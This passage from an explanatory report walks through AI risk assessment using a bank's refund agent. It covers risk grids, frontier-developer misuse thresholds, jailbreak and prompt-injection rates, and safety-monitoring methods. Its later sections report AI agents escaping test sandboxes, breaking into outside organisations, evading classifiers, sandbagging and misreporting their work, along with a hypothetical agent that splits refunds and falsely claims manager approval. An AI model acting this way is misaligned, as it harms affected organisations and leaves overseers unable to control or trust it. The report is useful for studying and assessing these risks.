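Many companies rate risks on a grid of likelihood and severity. Suppose the bank's grid has three levels for each. Likelihood is low below 1% a year, medium from 1% to 10%, and high above that. Severity is low below $1 million, medium up to $100 million, and high above that. The bank scores the levels 1, 2 and 3, then multiplies the likelihood score by the severity score.

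Discrimination has a high likelihood and medium severity, so it scores 3 × 2 = 6. Serious misuse has a low likelihood and high severity, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. Misuse still scores half as much as discrimination on the grid when the bank counts society's losses, even though the expected loss from misuse is then ten times that from discrimination.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that such errors are inherent in risk grids. With a typical grid, a company can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases fewer than 10%. Very different risks can also get the same rating. On the bank's grid, a 0.01% chance of losing $200 million would get the same score as serious misuse, though its expected loss of $20,000 is only 1/500 as large. Cox also found that two people could give opposite ratings to the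 same risk, and that a company can't work out from the ratings how best to divide its safety budget.

Grids do worst when the severe risks are rare and the mild ones are common. Suppose a simpler grid divides likelihood at 50% and loss at $50 million. A 40% chance of losing $35 million falls below both lines, so it gets a "low" rating, though the expected loss is $14 million. A 70% chance of losing $5 million and a 5% chance of losing $70 million both get a "medium" rating, but each has an expected loss of only $3.5 million. If all of a company's risks followed this pattern, ranking them at random would work better than using the grid. Cox called grids "worse than useless" in such cases, and the blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common. AI risks fit it fairly well, since chatbots give wrong answers every day but nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic.

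Companies also make their own mistakes with risk grids. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, reports that most papers in one review coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Multiplying the scores is also dubious, because a severity of 3 is not three times as bad as a severity of 1. On the bank's grid, it could be 10,000 times as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) makes a broader case against grids and recommends numerical ranges and probability distributions instead.

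The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends grids because they prompt discussion and give some consistency, though he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Cox advised companies to use grids with caution and explain the judgements behind them, but did not call for a ban. A grid is probably good enough for sorting rude replies and wrong account balances, because the bank can check it against thousands of past complaints, but the bank should not use one to dismiss a rare disaster.

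### Rating risks without past frequencies

For risks with no useful record, the bank can use scenarios, ranges and fixed limits.

A scenario describes step by step how a harm could happen. A thief might steal a customer's phone, open the chat window, persuade the agent to change the contact details on the account and then claim a series of refunds. The bank can check each step, starting with whether the agent can change contact details at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says this kind of modelling is at an early stage for frontier AI compared with other safety-critical industries. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a pathway for each of six risks, but acknowledges that each map shows only one way the harm could happen and gives no probabilities. The bank can therefore use a scenario to decide where to put a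 safeguard, but not whether to rank misuse above discrimination.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to rank two risks. Suppose the assessors don't trust their 0.1% estimate for serious misuse and put the true chance between 0.01% and 1%. The expected loss to society is then between $1 million and $100 million, so misuse is at least as large a risk as discrimination across the whole range. The bank's own expected loss from misuse is between $5,000 and $500,000, which is always smaller than its $1 million from discrimination. Neither ranking depends on where in the range the true chance lies, so the assessors don't need to agree on an exact figure.

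Ranges are less useful when experts disagree about how the harm would happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers, and that most work remains qualitative. The range may then be too wide to use for ranking risks. Companies can ask experts to narrow it, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the limits of expert judgement in this field have not been studied enough.

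A company can set a fixed limit without estimating how likely a harm is. The bank could cap the agent's refunds at a total of $20,000 a day. Unless the cap fails, the bank can't lose more than that in refunds in a day, however likely fraud is, and an auditor can test the cap. Frontier developers' capability thresholds work in a similar way. But someone has to choose the figure, and on a busy day the cap will delay honest customers' refunds. It also doesn't protect against data theft. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses limits for the most severe risks, but doesn't recommend any single method of estimating risk for regulators and developers to rely on.

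The bank should usually write the scenario first, because it can't choose a sensible limit without knowing what could go wrong. It needs a range only if it has to divide the same money or staff time between two risks.

### Recording exclusions

The bank's record should cover the risks it leaves out as well as those it assesses. Six entries might look like this:

| Risk | Decision | Reason | Owner | Review when |
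|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Assess | The agent may refuse more refunds to customers who write poor English | Head of customer service | Refund rules change |
| Fraud through the agent | Assess | The agent can read accounts and move money | Head of fraud prevention | The $200 limit rises |
| Agent exceeding its authority | Assess | One fault could affect many accounts | Head of payments | The agent gets a new tool |
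| Job losses | Assess | 600 staff do similar work | Head of human resources | Staffing plans change |
| Help with biological weapons | Check the developer's tests | The bank can't test the underlying model | Head of procurement | The vendor changes the model |
| Devaluation of creative work | Leave out | The agent produces nothing for publication | Chief risk officer | The bank uses AI in advertising |

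Each reason states a fact that another person could check. "Low risk" would not be enough, because a reader couldn't tell how long the assessor had considered the question.

### Partnership on AI's framework as a working tool

The bank's table covers one agent. If the bank buys three AI tools that each replace the work of 100 people, no single assessment will show all 300 jobs. In May 2026, Partnership on AI published a draft Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework, which covers the whole company.

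The idea came partly from Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), which reviewed what 50 of the world's largest companies had published. It found that 64% disclosed something about fairness or bias, but only 32% about effects on the workforce and 20% about risks or opportunities from their suppliers' use of AI.

Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* presents the framework as a resource for boards, senior executives and staff in strategy, compliance and risk, and a source of questions for investors. The framework covers a company's suppliers and customers as well as its own operations. It identifies the "substance" of risk, meaning the issues and activities a company should address, including effects on workers and AI-generated media. A company can then use a standard such as NIST's or ISO's for the risk management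 process.

The bank could work through the framework once a year to find risks that individual assessments miss, such as the 300 jobs or its dependence on one vendor. It would still have to assess each system separately, since a company-wide review can't show whether the refund agent treats customers fairly.

The bank also has to check how "risk" is defined. The *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, a companion draft from July 2026, follow investor reporting standards and define risks as things that could affect a company's cash flow, access to finance or cost of capital. They call effects on people, society and the environment "impacts". If the bank reported only risks, it would include the $50,000 expected loss from serious misuse but omit the $10 million impact.

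The companion draft also helps by including questions about who owns each area of risk and what threshold brings a problem to the board's attention. It allows for the many effects of AI that don't suit numerical measurement. But it calls on companies to disclose only material information, so a company could still decide that a remote risk isn't worth reporting.

Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI* describes the framework as open for public feedback, and the organisation has asked companies whether it covers the right topics. It is too early to know whether companies that use the framework find more risks. The programme's steering committee includes staff from Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and TikTok alongside civil society groups. The companies' involvement probably makes the framework more practical, but it could also make it less demanding.

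### Signs of bad scoping

An outsider can often recognise a badly chosen scope from the register alone. One sign is that every rare risk has a low rating, however severe it is. This means the assessors rated risks only by likelihood, or used a grid that had the same effect. A reviewer can check by sorting the register by severity. Serious misuse should then appear near the top of the bank's list, and someone should be able to explain how the bank is addressing it.

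Another sign is a risk with no owner, or one that belongs to "the AI working group", where each member can assume someone else is dealing with it. TechTarget reports that security teams in many organisations are taking on AI governance, while broader work on responsible AI often lacks a clear owner. The article relies mostly on executives at AI and security companies, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. Job loss is especially likely to have no owner, because the technology team that buys the agent usually doesn't decide how many staff the bank keeps.

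A register can also schedule annual reviews without requiring one when the system changes. If the bank reviews its agent every December and the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, the bank will rely for nine months on an assessment of a system it no longer uses.

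## Assessing misuse

When the bank relies on the underlying model's developer to assess bioweapons risk, it can't repeat the assessment itself, so it should at least know how such assessments work. Frontier developers assess misuse in broadly similar ways, and a deployer can use a smaller version of their procedures to assess its own product.

### How a developer assesses misuse

A developer starts by naming an actor and a harm. "Biological misuse" is too vague to test, so the developer might assess whether a model helps a science graduate with no laboratory experience produce a known virus. This scenario is specific enough for testers to recruit suitable people and decide what counts as success. The choice of actor affects the result, because an answer that saves a novice months of reading may be useless to a virologist.

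The developer then measures uplift, which is how much the model adds to what that actor could already do with search engines, textbooks and other tools. The added harm is roughly:

attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people a year try a certain kind of attack and 2% succeed. A model that raises the success rate to 3% increases the number of successful attacks from 20 to 30. If the model also leads another 500 people to try, the number rises to 45. Testers can measure the success rate, but they mostly have to guess how many people would try.

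Testers should measure the model's ability with its safeguards switched off, because an attacker may get around them. They then test the safeguards separately. These include refusals, which the developer trains into the model, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Developers also ban suspicious accounts.

Finally, the developer compares the model's ability with a capability threshold and decides whether and how to release it. It can release the model to everyone, block some uses, give the full version only to vetted customers, or hold the model back.

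### What the frameworks cover

A developer publishes its thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches them, in a frontier safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists 12 developers with such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

The table compares the three best-known frameworks, based on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's model reports (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three frameworks also cover risks from AI that speeds up AI research.

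| Framework | Misuse risks with a threshold | Example of a threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Critical cyber level: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons | Classifiers that block such help in real time |
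| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Cyber uplift level 1: the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Tighter security for the model and an internal review before outside release |

A deployer should check which risks a framework covers before relying on the developer's verdict. Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, and it calls that threshold exploratory. Anthropic tests hacking ability and filters cyber requests, but its policy, unlike the other two, has no cyber threshold. None of the three sets a threshold for ordinary fraud, so a bank can't assume that a model below every threshold is safe from misuse by fraudsters.

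Google DeepMind describes its process in the most detail. It sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones, so that a model triggers closer analysis before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches a main threshold, staff must write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added a lower tier for weapons risks that are significant but not severe.

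The framework defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but Google DeepMind can consider other companies' public models when deciding whether to release its own. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own model would add little risk. Even if that is correct for each release, the overall result can still be bad, because each careless release makes the next one look harmless. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some measures protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and Anthropic has made its commitment to pause depend partly on its lead over competitors.

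### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can do either of two things. One is to find zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't know about, and build working attacks on them. It must do this without human help, for flaws of every severity and in many well-defended critical systems. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal.

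On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it was still developing. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had them.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. However, the model might have seen the answers in training, and the test can't measure how much better the next model is. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-day flaws during the test.

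Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, though the threshold requires "many" systems and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI probably judged that the ability would carry over to others. That caution was sensible, because waiting for proof across many systems would have left Astra with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

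OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and release while it strengthened those safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts aren't independent, but OpenAI still could not have relied on refusals alone. Classifiers and account bans should stop many persistent attackers.

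OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It planned to extend access to more people who defend systems. The safeguards also affect customers not involved in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may wrongly flag legitimate work, and that a flagged task stops if a company connects its software directly to the model. A bank whose agent runs on Astra would need staff ready to finish any refund that was stopped partway.

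### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In the fuller wording given in *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, CB-1 covers significantly helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons, which require much rarer expertise.

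In September 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but below CB-2. The CB-1 placement was a precaution, since Anthropic found the model about as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively" treated as reaching CB-1. In discussing a closely related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold.

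The second half relies heavily on experts who tried to use the model for work relevant to novel weapons. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that a user without the right training would miss. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

Models at the same threshold can have different safeguards. Anthropic also treats its smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 has broader restrictions than either, which also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm. A deployer told only that its supplier's model is "at CB-1" therefore doesn't know which requests the filters will block.

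Such filters are hard to design because dangerous and useful work overlap. Researchers who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* points out. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one compromise, in which a classifier detects a restricted request and passes it to a model with less knowledge of biology. The company accepted that this would inconvenience legitimate researchers. It released its Mythos 5.1 model in two versions, a public one with extra restrictions and another for vetted users.

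### A laboratory trial with novices

Many tests of biological ability use written questions, but someone who answers correctly can still fail at the laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with minimal laboratory experience in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Participants worked on five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them.

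The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and to the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people in the AI group finished the whole sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the trial provides no evidence that the models helped or hindered people in finishing it.

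The partial results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

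Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a moderate reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

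An assessor can use the trial as evidence that test scores overstated how much mid-2025 models helped untrained people in a laboratory. But neither 5.2% nor even the upper limit of 2.62 is a reliable estimate for a model released in late 2026, because newer models may make fewer errors with DNA sequences and people are getting better at using them. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, developers had already released newer models. Results from trials like this will probably keep arriving too late to settle a release decision.

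The trial also doesn't contradict Anthropic's decisions. Most participants were undergraduates, fairly close to the people CB-1 describes, but they used models more than a year older than Opus 5.5. The trial provides almost no evidence about CB-2, which concerns the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons. Participants also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case.

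Cyber tests can keep up with new models more easily because hacking happens on a computer. Testers can measure something close to the real harm and repeat the test within days of a release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own is doubling in months. But a test network may lack the security staff who would notice an intruder, so the results are a more reliable measure of what a model can do than of how often real attacks would succeed.

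### What the bank can assess

The bank is better placed than the developer to work out who might abuse its refund agent, which pays up to $200 without staff approval. But the bank can't run a virology trial or search for zero-day flaws in browsers.

| Who might abuse it | What the agent gives them | What the logs might show |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen login | Refunds and account details | A new device, changed contact details, then a refund |
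| A customer who lies about a payment | An instant decision, with no employee to doubt the story | Repeated disputes just under $200 |
| A group with many accounts | Hundreds of chats at once | Shared devices or similar wording across accounts |
| An outsider who hides instructions in a payment description | A way to steer the agent without logging in | Actions that the customer never asked for |
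| An abusive partner who knows the password | A quick summary of where someone has spent money | Very little, because the login looks normal |
| A dishonest employee | A chance to loosen the agent's rules | Changes to its settings |

Dishonest people could already call the bank and lie, so the bank should compare the agent with its phone line to see how much risk the agent adds. Suppose a group can make 20 calls or open 400 chats in a day, and 5% of attempts succeed either way, earning an average of $100 each. The bank loses $100 a day through the phone line and $2,000 through the agent, even though the agent is no easier to fool than the staff. A test that measured only the success rate would miss this difference.

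The bank could limit each customer to a few disputes a month. But a group with 100 accounts could still claim $190 on each and take $19,000 in a day, just below the bank's daily cap of $20,000. So the bank also needs a limit on the combined claims from linked accounts.

The bank should ask the vendor which model and version it uses, then read the developer's system card. It can record the developer's conclusion about bioweapons risk and confirm that the safeguards apply to the version the vendor uses.

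Some of the developer's tests are directly relevant to fraud, such as those for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that an agent reads. On one benchmark, Anthropic found that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5, without the extra protections in its products. A vendor that switched from Opus to the smaller Haiku to save money could make the agent considerably easier to hijack, so the bank's contract should require notice of any such change.

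No developer will have tested whether this bank's agent would accept a false story about a card payment. The bank can test that itself by giving fraud staff dummy accounts and several days to obtain money they aren't owed. They should play each person in the table, including the outsider who can only send a payment with a message attached.

The bank should log each chat along with the records the agent opened, the refunds it made, the device used and any recent changes to the account. It also has to plan for false alarms. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and 50 are fraudulent. An alarm that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 2% of honest requests would flag 45 fraudulent requests and 199 honest ones. Staff would have to review 244 cases, of which fewer than one in five would be fraudulent. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 20 hours a day, which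 is work for roughly three employees. Without staff to do these reviews, the logs will mainly be useful for investigating fraud after the money is lost.

The bank has years of records on phone fraud, which give it a baseline that a developer assessing bioweapons risk lacks. It could decide in advance to launch only if the agent pays no more in false claims per 1,000 disputes than the phone staff do, and if testers can't get a refund sent to a new account. A pilot with a few thousand customers would check the first condition. It would probably understate organised fraud, since criminals need time to discover a new weakness, so the bank should keep refund limits low for the first months. If the agent fails either condition, the bank can still let it answer questions and leave refunds to staff.

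### Developers judge their own models

Developers write the thresholds, run most of the tests, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and then sell the model. Even honest developers therefore have a reason to interpret borderline evidence in the model's favour.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold shows the problem. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, reports that the threshold previously covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer version requires a model to be able to functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new threshold is harder to meet.

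In June 2026, soon after that change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* calls this judgement much less clear than those for earlier models, and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This raises the question of whether the model would have crossed the older threshold. The new wording may well be more precise, which helps testers. But when a developer rewords its own threshold shortly before a borderline case, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so for precision or for convenience.

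Outsiders also find it hard to repeat these assessments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. An expert's impression that a model has poor ideas is relevant evidence, but another expert might disagree. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes Google DeepMind's new lower tier but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

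The Astra decision is some evidence to the contrary. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's training and release, then declared that the model had crossed the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The declaration alone is weak evidence that OpenAI acted on the danger, because a claim of exceptional hacking ability can also attract customers who want to defend their systems. The delays are better evidence because they slowed OpenAI in a competitive market, although it made some of them after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

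Self-assessment is still more useful than no assessment, since critics can hold the company to a published threshold. A deployer should treat the developer's conclusion as the opinion of an interested party and give more weight to results that outsiders have reproduced. It should also check whether the threshold's wording changed between models.

### Outsiders whom the company cannot observe

Misuse is also hard to assess because a developer doesn't know how many of its users want to make a weapon, and the capable ones will try to look like ordinary researchers. They can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several accounts or several companies' models. If someone steals a model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download, the developer may have no logs of its use.

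Uncertainty about who will attack is a good reason to distrust any precise probability of misuse, but a weaker reason to skip the assessment. A company can still measure how much its model would help an attacker and how well its safeguards work.

A lack of known incidents is weak evidence too. Google DeepMind lets past misuse attempts influence how strong its safeguards must be, which is reasonable for fraud, where attempts are common. For bioweapons, having no known incidents might mean that nobody has tried, that the safeguards worked, or that the developer missed the attempt.

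The bank can similarly miss misuse of its agent. If a thief persuades the agent to reveal a customer's address and uses it to open an account with a phone company, the phone company loses the money, and the bank's logs show only a short, polite chat. The bank would probably learn of the fraud only from the customer or the phone company, so its fraud team needs a way for both to report such cases and should search the agent's logs whenever it receives a report.

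## Assessing misaligned behaviour

The bank's refund agent could also pay out money wrongly when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose the bank has told the agent to resolve complaints quickly, and a customer asks for a $600 refund. The agent can refund only $200 without staff approval, so it makes three payments of $200 and tells the customer that a manager agreed. The bank never authorised the agent to split refunds or lie about approval.

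An assessor looks for four kinds of misaligned behaviour:

- deception, such as the false statement about the manager;
- exceeding authority, such as splitting a payment to get round a limit;
- gaming tests, in which a system earns a good score without doing the task as intended;
- resisting correction, such as continuing to pay refunds after staff tell it to stop.

A company can check what a system did against what it was allowed to do and what it reported, so the assessor doesn't have to decide whether the system has intentions. The assessor also has to work out how much harm the system could do where the company uses it. A misaligned meeting summariser can mislead its readers, the bank's agent can move money, and an agent inside a frontier developer may be able to reach the computers that train the next model.

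### How a developer assesses a model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, shows the main steps in assessing misaligned behaviour. Anthropic starts with a threat model, a description of how the harm could happen. This threat model covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can access sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing. If such a system acted against its developer's intentions, it could irreversibly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe.

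**Behavioural tests.** An automated audit scores the model for behaving harmfully, misleading users and taking troubling actions on its own initiative. Separate tests measure honesty, including whether the model passes on flawed results without comment. The UK AI Security Institute also ran tests. Opus 5 was Anthropic's best-behaved model to date on the audit, but it surprisingly often gave confident answers that it was unsure of.

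Anthropic also tests whether the model could evade safeguards if it tried, and whether it might be sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test of dangerous abilities). A model that is bad at hiding its actions is less dangerous because monitoring will probably catch it.

Researchers study the calculations inside the model as well as the text it produces. Anthropic uses this work mainly to check whether it can trust the results of its other assessments. For example, a model might treat a scenario as a test without writing that down, and researchers can look for signs of this in those calculations.

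Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and all were aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, ten million responses could include up to 1,000 such attempts, and the figure excludes any that the monitoring missed.

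Finally, people at Anthropic weigh this evidence and rate the risk. The card also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. That review might catch a contradiction, but it is a poor substitute for an outside one, because the assessment is partly about whether Claude is honest.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began escaping on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

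OpenAI had missed several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The technical report gives the dates:

- On 8 May, an agent in training could not finish a task without the internet, so it tried to get round the block.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
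- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

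OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these dates, but outsiders have not checked all of them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

More cases emerged as OpenAI reviewed its models' actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that an experimental model had accessed an Australian health system database. OpenAI has said it could find further incidents. Agents also targeted United Nations systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

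Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July, it disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders can't easily confirm this because it did not name the organisations.

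All of these incidents happened in training, testing or internal use, so a developer that waits until just before release to assess misalignment would start too late. In California, SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to address the risks of using their models internally.

### How "very low" became "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 as very low but not fully negligible. They published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR. Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating, mainly because it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own and did not think the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

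Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low, largely by comparing it with Fable 5, an earlier model that it had already given the same rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying behaviour. This method saves a great deal of work, but any mistake in assessing the first model carries over to the next. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July. Six days later, it disclosed that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had taken part in the break-ins.

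In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. The rating was still "low" for Opus 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the November rating but complains that Anthropic's assessments of this kind are "ultimately a function of vibes". In his view, the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression, though this usually leads to good decisions. The criticism is fair, but it would be hard to do much better, since nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

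A deployer could easily misread these ratings. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. A model could solve most scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

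The model with the 39% rate therefore had a "very low" rating before the incidents, while the model with the 3.1% rate has a worse rating, "low". These ratings may still be consistent, because they also depend on how capable the model is, what it can reach inside Anthropic and how confident the company is in its evidence. But a bank can't use the rating to estimate how often its agent will exceed a refund limit.

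### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar report in the New York Times.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication. OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further for use in later versions.

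GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect: it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. Deployers face the same trade-off. Before accepting a vendor upgrade that gives up less often, the bank should repeat its tests of whether the agent stays within its authority.

The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercially important release. The press accounts give no scores or threshold, so it is harder to tell how demanding OpenAI's standard is. The earlier GPT-6 Astra passed despite a mixed record. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version in simulations with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute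 reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. OpenAI's standard evidently allows some unauthorised behaviour in a model without its safeguards, so a deployer needs to know which safeguards its own version has.

### Why a clean test is weak evidence

A thousand clean runs can't rule out a rare failure, as the example of the wholesaler's invoice agent showed. The calculation for that agent also assumed that it behaves the same way in tests and in real work, which is increasingly doubtful. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use.

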